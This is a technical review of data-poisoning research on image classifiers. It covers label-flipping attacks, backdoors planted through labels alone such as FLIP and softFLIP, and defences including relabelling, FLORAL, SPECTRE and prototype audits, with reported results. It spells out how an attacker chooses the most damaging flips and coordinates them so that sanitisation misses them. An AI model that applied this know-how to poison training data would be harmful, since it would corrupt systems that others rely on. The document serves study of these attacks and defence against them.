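An attacker who can edit the label file can change the labels of 500 out of 600 black cats to "truck" and leave the labels of all other cats unchanged. Independent random errors would almost never produce this pattern.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Some attackers want to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. Others want to change its answers on a few chosen images and keep it accurate on everything else. Others want to plant a backdoor, so that the classifier misbehaves only when an image contains a trigger. Anyone with correctly labelled test images can notice the first kind of attack, because it lowers accuracy on those images. The second kind is harder to notice this way, because changing the answer for one image in a test set of 600 moves accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and the chosen image may not be in the test set at all.

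Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the loss, the features and all the training data, and has a separate validation set. They call this unrealistic, but it allows them to study the worst case. An attacker who knows less can train a substitute model on similar data and flip the labels that most affect that model. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2017 attack that worked against several kinds of linear model without access to their details.

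An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can still flip labels at random, which is how *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines multi-class label flipping. This attack has the same effect as random label noise, which often leaves the best classifier unchanged.

The last part of the threat is the budget, usually a maximum number or share of flips. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) uses a more general version in which each label has its own cost and the attacker has a fixed total to spend. A crowd worker, for example, can change their own answers at no cost but cannot change anyone else's. Someone with access to the whole file can change any label, but each extra flip raises the risk that an audit will find one.

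### Altered images with believable labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters a training image instead of its label, which still looks right. For example, they might slightly change the pixels in a photograph of a dog until its feature vector resembles that of a particular photograph of a fish. A person checking the training set still sees a dog labelled "dog", but the trained classifier has learned to classify images with features like those of the fish as "dog".

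Label flips leave no strange-looking artefacts in the image, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* counts as an advantage for the attacker. But anyone who compares the image with its label can usually see the error, so careful manual relabelling removes most flips, but does nothing against clean-label poisoning.

Attackers who can change the inputs as well as the labels have more power. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested such attacks against defences that remove suspicious training examples. The attacks still raised test error by 15% to 20%, and the paper concludes that changing labels alone gives an attacker little power by comparison. In its label-only attack, the attacker adds mislabelled examples to a clean training set and leaves the original correct labels in place, whereas an attacker who edits existing labels also removes a correct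 label with every flip.

### Searching for the most harmful flips

Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 if not, and let cᵢ be the cost of that flip. The attacker's problem is

maximise over z: Σ L(f_z(x), y), summed over the images (x, y) in a set V

where f_z minimises Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ(z)), and Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C

V contains the images the attacker wants the classifier to fail on, with their correct labels. It could be a large validation set or a single photograph. The second line describes ordinary training on the altered labels yᵢ(z), possibly with a penalty on the weights, and limits the total cost to C. The attacker's problem includes this training, so the attacker has to train a classifier to find out exactly what a set of flips does.

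An attacker can't feasibly try every set of labels to flip. With two classes, there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues started such a search on a 12-core computer and gave up after a month. With ten classes, the attacker also has to choose one of nine wrong classes for each flip.

Paudice and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Flip one training label, retrain the classifier and measure its loss on the validation set.
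2. Restore the label and repeat the test for every other label.
3. Keep the flip that did the most damage.
4. Start again from the altered labels, until the budget runs out.

This takes 1,810 training runs for 20 flips among 100 labels. It can miss labels that do harm only when the attacker flips them together. It is also far too slow for a large image dataset, since 500 flips among 50,000 labels would take about 25 million runs.

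Attackers of neural networks therefore estimate the effect of a flip without retraining. One such estimate, the influence function, approximates the change in the loss on a test image as

−gᵀH⁻¹(gᵢ′ − gᵢ)

up to a constant factor. Here g is the gradient of the loss on the test image, gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the gradients for training image i before and after the flip, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If only a two-class final layer is trainable, gᵢ′ − gᵢ is simply the feature vector of image i or its negative, because the predicted probability cancels. The most harmful labels therefore tend to belong to images with features similar to those of the test image.

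### A prediction as a sum of labels

The calculation becomes exact for a linear classifier that fits its labels by least squares on features from a frozen encoder. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use this form. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, let X be a table with one training image's features in each row, and let h be the features of a new image. The classifier's score is

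Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ, with α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h

where λI is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The classifier answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights αᵢ depend only on the images, provided that λ stays fixed, so a label flip cannot change them. Flipping label i changes the score by −2αᵢyᵢ, and the effects of several flips simply add up.

Suppose that a training set has eight labels, whose contributions αᵢyᵢ to one prediction sum to 0.40:

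| Label | Contribution | Score after flipping this label alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 6 | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| 7 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 8 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

Flipping the first label alone reverses the prediction. Flipping the second alone produces a tie, and no other single flip changes the prediction. Three of the eight flips strengthen the original prediction. A flip chosen at random lowers the score by 0.10 on average, while the attacker's best flip lowers it by 0.60.

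The gap between chosen and random flips remains in larger datasets. Suppose a dataset has 1,800 training images, 225 with each kind of contribution, and every contribution is 225 times smaller, so that the score is still 0.40. An attacker who picks the largest contributions needs 151 flips, or 8.4% of the labels, to make the score negative. The same number of random flips leaves it at about 0.33. With random flips, the expected score stays positive until half the labels are wrong, as with symmetric noise between two classes.

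This also removes the need for a search when the target is a single image. The attacker sorts the labels by their contribution and flips them, largest first, until the answer changes. An attack on overall accuracy is harder, because the same label contributes differently to every test image. Relabelling a dog as a fish makes the classifier more likely to get similar dogs wrong, but it can also make it more certain about real fish.

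With more than two classes, the choice of new label matters too. Each class has its own score, and the model predicts the class with the highest. Changing a label from the highest-scoring class to the second-highest lowers the first score and raises the second, which closes the gap between them twice as fast as changing the label to a third class.

### Attacks on support vector machines

The first attacks in this line of work targeted support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM also predicts from a weighted sum of training labels, but it learns the weights during training, and they change when the labels do. The training examples with non-zero weights, called support vectors, determine the decision boundary. This boundary is flat with a linear kernel, but a radial kernel makes each example's influence fade with distance, so the boundary can curve around small groups of examples.

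In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), who were concerned with spam filters and intrusion detection, looked for the set of labels whose flips would most increase the error on a separate validation set. They also proposed a defence that assumes each label is flipped independently with the same probability μ. Training a support vector machine uses the product of the two labels, yᵢyⱼ, for every pair of examples. Under the defence's assumption, flips multiply the average product for two different examples by (1 − 2μ)², or 0.64 at μ = 0.1. The defence applies this factor during training, which spreads the weights more evenly over the examples.

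Xiao and colleagues developed a faster attack, ALFA. It searches for flipped labels that the original classifier fits poorly but a classifier trained on them would fit well. ALFA trains a classifier on a weighted mixture of original and flipped labels, shifts the weights towards the flips that best meet this goal, and repeats. After five to ten rounds, it makes the flips with the largest weights. This took about three seconds for 300 training examples.

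They compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules. "Nearest first" flips examples close to the boundary, as a careless annotator might. "Furthest first" flips the clearest examples. The table gives the percentage of 200 training labels that each attack had to flip before the classifier was no better than guessing. Gisette consists of features from handwritten digits, and satimage consists of satellite measurements.

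| Dataset and kernel | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gisette, linear | 47.0 | 61.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| Gisette, radial | 38.7 | 70.8 | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| Satimage, linear | 45.4 | 70.3 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
| Satimage, radial | 41.8 | 68.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

With the radial kernel, ALFA needed the fewest label flips on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel, another strategy needed fewer flips on five of them, so Xiao and colleagues go too far in claiming that ALFA always needs the fewest. Most of the benefit there came from flipping the labels of clear examples rather than borderline ones. Oyen and colleagues likewise found that errors deep inside a class do the most harm.

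The defence by Biggio and colleagues withstood random flips but still lost much of its accuracy under ALFA. It assumes that label errors are independent and equally likely, as in random noise, but an attacker has no reason to flip labels that way. The same objection applies to any noise-tolerant training method that assumes symmetric errors.

### Dogs against fish

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how many training labels an attacker must flip to change a classifier's prediction for one image. They ran the test for comparison with their own classifier, which comes with a guarantee against a limited number of flips. The task was to tell dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, with 900 training images and 300 test images of each. The attacked classifier had no defence and used a pretrained network with only the last layer trained.

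To change how a model classifies a given test image, one attack flips the training label with the greatest estimated influence, recalculates the estimates and repeats. For more than 99% of the test images, 23 or fewer flips (at most 1.3% of the 1,800 training labels) were enough to change that image's classification.

They attacked each test image separately. The 23 flipped labels that changed the classification of one photograph could be different from those that changed the next, so the result does not mean that one set of 23 flips would ruin the classifier. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack aimed at each one individually. The second task was to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7.

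| Flips aimed at each image | Accuracy, dogs and fish (1,800 labels) | Accuracy, digits (13,007 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 29.3% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 0% | 91.6% |
| 500 | not reported | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 15.0% |

The size of the training set explains only part of the difference. Ten flips are 0.6% of the dog and fish labels, and 100 flips are 0.8% of the digit labels, yet the attacks failed on far more of the digits. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that more complex datasets and classifiers are more vulnerable. They also describe their attacks as rudimentary, so stronger attacks may need fewer flips on both tasks.

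The earlier conclusion that label flips are weak was about the average error over a whole test set. It is consistent with the dog and fish result, because an attacker with one target can use the entire budget on the few labels that affect that target.

### Relabelling by neighbours

The most common defence is label sanitisation, in which the defender removes or corrects suspicious labels before training. Paudice and colleagues compare each training example with its k nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold, the example takes that label. Their main test used two classes and a threshold of one half, which the most common label always reaches, so the neighbours' vote replaces every label in the training set.

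They tested relabelling on three tasks with 100 training examples each. Their greedy attack flipped 20 of the labels and multiplied the error of a linear classifier by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error almost back to its original level on all three. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it also changed some correct labels.

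The experiment considerably favoured the defence. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not alter, the same number as in the training set. A defender with that many trusted labels could have trained on them directly. The flipped labels were also easy to find, because the greedy attack tends to pick examples far from the boundary, where correctly labelled neighbours outvote them.

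An attacker who expects this defence can flip labels in groups. Of the 600 black cats, 500 are labelled "truck", so most of a black cat's nearest neighbours have that label too. Relabelling would then leave the wrong labels in place and change many of the 100 correct ones to "truck". Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated flips call for more advanced methods.

Later tests showed that relabelling can do worse than no defence. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tried it against alfa-tilt, an attack described by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. With 25% of the labels flipped on the digits 1 and 7, a support vector machine reached 71.3% accuracy without a defence but only 52.6%, close to guessing, with relabelling.

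### Training against flipped labels

Bal and colleagues propose a method that does not try to find the attacker's flips. Their method, FLORAL, adds flips of its own during training, so that the classifier cannot depend too heavily on any single label. It is a form of adversarial training that alters labels instead of images. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their current weight in the support vector machine.
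2. Take the examples at the top of the ranking and flip the labels of a random selection of them.
3. Adjust the weights by one gradient step on these labels, then move them back within the limits that a support vector machine requires.

The next round starts from the new weights and flips a different selection of labels. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the procedure reversed only about 25% to 35% of the attacker's flips.

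The table shows accuracy at the end of training on the digits 1 and 7, the only image task in the study. "Weight-based" is the same kind of attack that FLORAL uses on itself. The clustering filter discards examples that look out of place.

| Method | No flips | Weight-based, 10% | Weight-based, 25% | Alfa-tilt, 10% | Alfa-tilt, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 97.0% | 71.3% |
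| Relabelling by neighbours | 97.7% | 97.7% | 79.5% | 97.8% | 52.6% |
| Clustering filter | 99.0% | 97.4% | 82.2% | 97.4% | 73.4% |
| Small neural network | 99.3% | 93.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 73.9% |
| FLORAL | 99.1% | 97.8% | 83.0% | 98.2% | 78.8% |

FLORAL did best under both attacks and lost almost no accuracy when no labels were flipped, but relabelling came within half a point of it when 10% were flipped. Alfa-tilt is the fairer test, because FLORAL is trained against the same kind of flip that the weight-based attack uses. With 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL still misclassified about one digit in five, whereas every method in the table is almost perfect on this task with clean labels.

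The ranking also depends on when training stops. At its best point during training, the clustering filter reached 88.7% under the weight-based attack at 25%, compared with 85.3% for FLORAL. A neural network trained on altered images peaked at 82.4% under alfa-tilt, slightly above FLORAL's 81.1%. A defender would need trustworthy validation labels to find those points.

In a test on film reviews, much of FLORAL's apparent benefit over a fine-tuned language model came from the type of classifier. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy and the language model 77.2%, but an ordinary support vector machine trained on the same fixed features as FLORAL reached 85.8%.

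Bal and colleagues warn that their method, FLORAL, may perform differently under other attacks. In all these tests, the attacker chose the flips before FLORAL began training. An attacker who knew the defender was using FLORAL could choose flips that work against it in particular.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

All the image attacks described above were experiments on public datasets, so they don't show how often anyone poisons labels in practice. Paudice and colleagues mention reports of real attacks on antivirus engines, spam filters and systems that detect fake profiles or news, but none on an image dataset. Their statement also covers attempts to evade a trained classifier, not just poisoning.

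Label poisoning would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a deliberate flip and an honest mistake look the same in a label file. The 23 flips in the dog and fish experiment were 1.3% of the labels, while reviewers confirmed errors in 5.8% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set. An auditor who found those 23 wrong labels would need evidence of intent, such as a record of who had changed the file.

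## Backdoors planted through labels alone

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker changes images as well as labels. For example, they might copy some photographs of trucks, add a trigger to each copy, label the copies "deer" and put them in the training set. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner or a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. The trained classifier still recognises ordinary trucks but classifies a truck with the trigger as a deer. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary images, barely changes, so measuring it doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attack success rate is the fraction of test images with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker's chosen class.

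Suppose a triggered truck's feature vector is the sum of a part shared by all trucks and a part t produced by the trigger. Thousands of correctly labelled trucks keep the weights on the shared part favouring "truck". Only triggered images contain t, and all of them are labelled "deer", so their gradients along t point in the same direction. The network soon treats t as strong evidence for "deer".

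The same reasoning suggests that planting a backdoor requires changing the images. If no training image contains the trigger, no feature vector has a component along t, so no label can move the weights in that direction. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) reports that people therefore considered models trained on clean images safe from backdoors.

Tests of knowledge distillation supported this view. In distillation, a student network trains on clean images, using the probabilities predicted by a teacher network as labels. Jha and colleagues gave a teacher an ordinary backdoor with a 99.9% success rate. Its student reached 94.4% clean accuracy, but the trigger worked on only 0.2% of images.

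But natural images probably contain weak traces of many triggers, so their feature vectors can have small components along t. Relabeling an image changes the direction in which that image pushes the weights. The small pushes from many well-chosen images could then add up to the push that triggered images would have produced.

### How FLIP chooses labels

In FLIP, an attack designed by Jha and colleagues, the attacker privately trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, then searches for labels that would make training on the clean images follow the same course. The attacker flips labels where the search results differ most clearly from the true labels. The victim receives unaltered images with some wrong labels, trains as usual, and ends up with a similar backdoor.

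The table shows results for a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger and triggered trucks sent to "deer".

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% |

Jha and colleagues put the cost of flipping 2% of the labels at 1.8 points of clean accuracy, although their detailed results give 1.7.

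Simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip did much worse. Relabelling 1,000 random trucks as deer gave a success rate of 16.2%, and choosing the trucks whose pixels best matched the trigger gave 17.9%. Both methods reached about 95% with 5,000 flips, but that meant relabelling every truck in the CIFAR-10 training set. The classifier could then no longer recognise trucks even without the trigger, and clean accuracy fell by more than nine points.

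FLIP also has weaknesses. With 1,500 flipped labels, a three-pixel trigger succeeded only 29.9% of the time. The wave pattern succeeded 69.5% of the time on VGG-19, a much larger network, and 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset. When the attacker could see only a fifth of the training images, the success rate was 21.8%.

The attacker doesn't have to know the victim's exact network. Labels chosen for a ResNet-32 gave a success rate of 98.0% on a ResNet-18, 63.0% on VGG-19, and 40.2% when the victim trained only the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Freezing the encoder therefore weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it, at least when the attacker had not planned for that encoder.

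Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later re-tested FLIP in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, with less favourable results. They found that it was highly sensitive to the victim's architecture and failed on traffic signs, Tiny-ImageNet and even MNIST. Averaged over six datasets, a success rate above 50% often came with a drop of more than eight points in clean accuracy.

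The results disagree partly because Xu and colleagues count triggered images from every class except the target, whereas the table above counts only trucks. When Jha and colleagues also attacked every class, the success rate with 1,000 flips fell to 88.9%, which is not enough to explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, so their re-test is not neutral.

### The distillation variant

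An attacker who supplies a teacher model's predictions has more freedom than one who flips labels, because each label is a list of probabilities and the attacker can make every label slightly wrong. Jha and colleagues call this version softFLIP. On a ResNet-18 student, it succeeded 98.7% of the time with a clean accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 94.1% for training on correct labels.

When the corrupted labels were blended with the true ones, with a weight of 0.8 on the true labels, the trigger still worked 86.1% of the time. At a weight of 0.9, it worked 33.6% of the time. The earlier result that distillation removes backdoors therefore holds when the teacher merely contains one, but not when an attacker designs the teacher's outputs to pass it on.

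### Searching the trained model

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that backdoors with wrong labels are easier to expose than clean-label ones, which alter only the images. But *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label backdoors generally require more altered images and succeed less often.

Checking 50,000 images by hand is expensive, so most defences score the training examples automatically, delete the most suspicious ones and train on the rest. Three well-known defences first train a model on the suspect data and then examine its feature vectors, one labelled class at a time:

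- Activation clustering splits the feature vectors of a class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect.
- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the feature vectors vary most. As *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes it, the method then scores each image by how strongly it lines up with that direction.
- SPECTRE, published in 2021, also looks for an unusual direction, but first rescales the feature vectors so that correctly labelled images vary equally in all directions.

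Rescaling matters when ordinary variation is larger than the effect of the attack. Suppose correctly labelled deer images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and planted images make up a tenth of the class and lie 5 units from the centre of the correct images in the second direction. The variance of the whole class is 100 in the first direction and 3.25 in the second, so spectral signatures picks the first and misses the planted images. Dividing each direction by the standard deviation of the correct images changes the variances to 1 and 3.25. The method then picks the second direction, where the planted images lie 5 standard deviations from the centre.

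The defender doesn't know which images are correct, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which estimate the centre and spread in a way that a minority of outliers can't distort much. Ordinary estimates would include the planted images, and rescaling by them would set every variance to exactly 1 and hide the attack. In the simplest version of the score, which *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses, each image gets

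(v·h̃)²

where h̃ is its rescaled feature vector, measured from the robust centre, and v is the direction of greatest remaining variance. The full score combines several directions.

Jha and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE against an attack that flipped 1,500 labels. The attack still succeeded 86.3% of the time after activation clustering and 79.4% after spectral signatures. With SPECTRE, the success rate was only 1.7% and clean accuracy was 91.5%, so they recommended it to practitioners.

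SPECTRE has two known weaknesses. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) lists its cutoff as 1.5 times the share of planted examples, a share that a real defender doesn't know. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against a different kind of backdoor, hidden in small synthetic training sets. SPECTRE worked on some datasets but couldn't separate the planted examples on CIFAR-10.

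Xu and colleagues tested nine other defences against FLIP. Across these defences, FLIP's success rate averaged 53.2% and ranged from 17.2% to 99.0%. Their own label-only attack, which relabels images that share a natural feature, still averaged 87.0%.

Xu and colleagues also tested five noise-tolerant training methods, including DivideMix, against their own attack, and none stopped it. Confident learning also failed to isolate the planted labels, because the network was as confident in them as in many correct ones. The researchers limit this finding to the settings they used, but it resembles the case of the black cats labelled "truck", whose shared feature makes the wrong labels easy to learn.

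### Neighbour and prototype scores

All three older defences use features learned partly from the planted labels. In the October 2026 preprint *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam asked whether the choice of features matters more than the calculation performed on them. They kept the labels and detectors fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features.

Their detectors compare each image with its label in one of two ways. The neighbour score looks at the k images with the most similar feature vectors:

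d(i) = (number of the k nearest neighbours whose label differs from that of image i) / k

With k = 20, a truck labelled "deer" scores 0.95 if 19 of its neighbours have labels other than "deer". A simple rule deletes every image that scores above 0.5. Paudice and colleagues used a similar vote to correct labels instead of deleting images.

The prototype score compares an image with the average of each class. The prototype μ_c is the average feature vector of all images labelled c, scaled to a length of 1. If f is the feature vector of image i and y its label, the score is

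p(i) = max over c of (f·μ_c) − f·μ_y

A truck image labelled "deer" might have a similarity of 0.8 to the truck prototype and 0.3 to the deer prototype, which gives a score of 0.5. An image closest to its own label's prototype scores 0, as about 92% of the training images did.

Planted labels contaminate the prototypes, because trucks labelled "deer" pull the deer average towards trucks. Dey and Islam therefore also tested a trimmed version, which computes each prototype, drops the 20% of images in the class furthest from it, and recomputes the average from the rest.

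The neighbour score is coarser because it can take only 21 values when k = 20. In one attack, 396 images tied at the maximum of 1, so the order in which the detector would delete them depended only on their position in the dataset.

### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers usually evaluate such scores with AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen planted label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unplanted one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the detector's average precision as it flags more of the planted labels. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of labels that are planted, which is 0.03 in these experiments.

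AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when few labels are wrong. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 labels are planted, and a detector ranks 1,500 correct labels as most suspicious, then all the planted ones, then the other 47,000. Each planted label outranks 97% of the correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.97. But a defender who deletes the top 1,500 images removes only correctly labeled ones. The AUPRC, 0.31, reflects this failure much better.

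### The same test on different features

Dey and Islam used FLIP to flip 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels and trained a ResNet-32 on the poisoned data. For the attack that makes the model classify dog images containing the trigger as cats, the neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's own features, barely better than chance. The AUROC rose to 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a frozen encoder trained without CIFAR-10 labels, and to 0.995 on features from a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels.

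The AUPRC values show the same pattern. Each cell gives the truck-to-deer attack first and the dog-to-cat attack second.

| Source of the features | Neighbour score | Trimmed prototype score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the planted labels | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |
| ResNet-32 trained on correct labels | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

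Training on the planted labels hides them because the final layer computes its scores from the feature vector alone. To fit the label "deer" to a photograph of a truck, the network has to change its earlier layers until the photograph's features resemble those of deer and produce a high deer score. The photograph's nearest neighbours are then mostly images labelled "deer", so the neighbour score does not flag its label as wrong. Jha and colleagues had already observed the features of planted images moving into the target class during training.

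With a frozen encoder, a truck keeps its truck-like features whatever label it carries.

The control network, trained on correct labels, shows that a ResNet-32 can produce good features for this test, so the poor result on the poisoned model does not mean that such features are unsuitable. The control could not be used as a defence, because it requires the correct labels, which a defender does not have. Its result is also optimistic, because the network had learned the correct label of every image it was helping to check.

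The poisoned model's loss identifies planted labels slightly better than its features do. On the dog-to-cat attack, ranking labels by loss gave an AUPRC of 0.10, against 0.05 for the neighbour score on the same model. But to catch 90% of the planted labels by loss, a defender would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, well over half the dataset. With the trimmed prototype score on DINOv2, the defender would delete 2,082 correctly labelled images to catch the same share.

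Switching to a frozen encoder does not help every defence. Within the images labelled "cat", activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method looks for a separate group inside a class and never compares an image with its label. Dey and Islam argue that the poisoned model creates such a group by learning the trigger. An encoder that has never learned the trigger separates the images labelled "cat" by some other difference.

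### Deleting images and training again

To test whether detection led to a safer classifier, Dey and Islam deleted the suspect images and trained a ResNet-32 from scratch on the rest. The table gives averages over three training runs. The prototype audit uses the trimmed score with the small DINOv2 model.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
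| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype audit removed the backdoor planted by the truck-to-deer attack and brought clean accuracy to within half a percentage point of the 92.6% that the network reached with correct labels. The audit deleted 2,981 images. The attacker had flipped only 1,500 labels, so at least 1,481 of the deleted images had correct labels, but losing them did little harm.

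After the audit, the dog-to-cat attack still succeeded 24.3% of the time. A network trained on correct labels misclassifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the attack accounts for about 18 points of the remaining success rate. The corresponding error for triggered trucks and deer is only 0.1%.

The SPECTRE result on truck to deer is close to the one Jha and colleagues reported, so Dey and Islam's comparison uses a sound implementation. At first they wrongly ranked SPECTRE's scores across the whole dataset, although the method calibrates them separately for each class. On the dog-to-cat attack, this placed 2,372 of 2,728 deletions outside the class that held nearly all the planted labels, and SPECTRE found 23% of the planted labels. It found 81% with the same number of deletions inside that class.

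SPECTRE deletes a fifth of every class because the defender doesn't know which class to search, although most of the planted labels are in one. If the defender knew the target class, SPECTRE would be roughly as efficient as the prototype audit on the dog-to-cat attack. It would find 83% of the planted labels and lose 1,739 correct ones, while the audit finds 90% and loses 2,082.

Without that hint, the older defences destroy far more good data. This table shows how many correctly labelled images each method deletes by the time it has caught at least 90% of the planted labels:

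| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reaches 90% |
| Prototype audit | 69 | 2,082 |

"Never" here means that deleting half of every class was still not enough. A defender couldn't stop at exactly 90%, because that requires knowing which labels are planted. The retraining test instead used a rule that anyone can apply, the neighbour score's cutoff of 0.5, which led to the 2,981 and 2,728 deletions. At that cutoff, the neighbour score flagged 91.3% of the planted labels on truck to deer but only 67.7% on dog to cat.

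Running the frozen encoder also takes little time. Dey and Islam estimate that the prototype audit and the final training together take 1.08 times as long as a single training run. SPECTRE takes twice as long as a single run, because the defender has to train a model on the suspect labels before looking for poisoned ones.

### Higher AUROC, weaker protection

Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype score on the dog-to-cat attack, yet left far more of the backdoor in place. Dey and Islam ran it on the same DINOv2 features and made every detector delete the same 2,728 images:

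| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score | 0.967 | 0.35 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Prototype score | 0.951 | 0.67 | 91.7% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype score | 0.951 | 0.73 | 92.0% | 25.7% |

A defender who chose a score by its AUROC would pick the neighbour score or confident learning, and the attack would succeed at least twice as often as with the prototype scores. AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, but the defender deletes only the top 5%, and the prototype scores place many more of the planted labels in that 5%. Confident learning also did poorly on the truck-to-deer attack, leaving a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 0.2% for the trimmed prototype score.

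Partial clean-up can fail because a backdoor can work with fewer flipped labels. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, 300 flips gave a success rate of 54.9%, and 500 gave 87.2%. A detector that finds two thirds of 1,500 planted labels leaves 500. Those may be less effective than the 500 an attacker would choose first, but they can still preserve much of the backdoor's effect.

Dey and Islam conclude that detection scores in general are a poor guide to protection. Their evidence is strong against AUROC but weaker against AUPRC, which favoured the trimmed prototype score over confident learning on all four pairs of classes they attacked. AUPRC ranked the trimmed prototype score above the untrimmed one, although the untrimmed one left a slightly lower attack success rate. But the difference of 2.7 points is about the size of the variation between training runs. AUPRC also failed to separate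 confident learning from the neighbour score, although their success rates differed by nearly 14 points. Retraining the classifier tests protection more directly, but measuring attack success requires the trigger, which a defender facing a real attack doesn't have.

### Classes that look alike

The audit probably works less well on dogs and cats because the encoder places some dogs near cats. Dey and Islam counted the images in each source class that have at least half of their nearest neighbours in the target class. If an attacker gives such an image the target's label, its neighbour score stays at or below 0.5 and the image looks normal.

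| Attack | Such images | Success rate, no defence | Success rate after prototype audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the backdoor when the count was zero, but left about a quarter of triggered images misclassified when the count was above zero, regardless of its size. Dey and Islam note that the evidence for the zero case comes from a single pair, although 29 of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10 have a count of zero. Computing the count also requires correct labels, so a defender with a suspect dataset can't use it directly to predict whether the audit will work.

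### One dataset and one working trigger

All these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32, 1,500 flips and the wave-pattern trigger. Dey and Islam also tried a patch in one corner, but it reached a success rate of only 32.4%. Jha and colleagues had reached 99.9% with the patch in all four corners, so the failure is little evidence for or against either study. Because of it, though, the claims about defence rest on one trigger.

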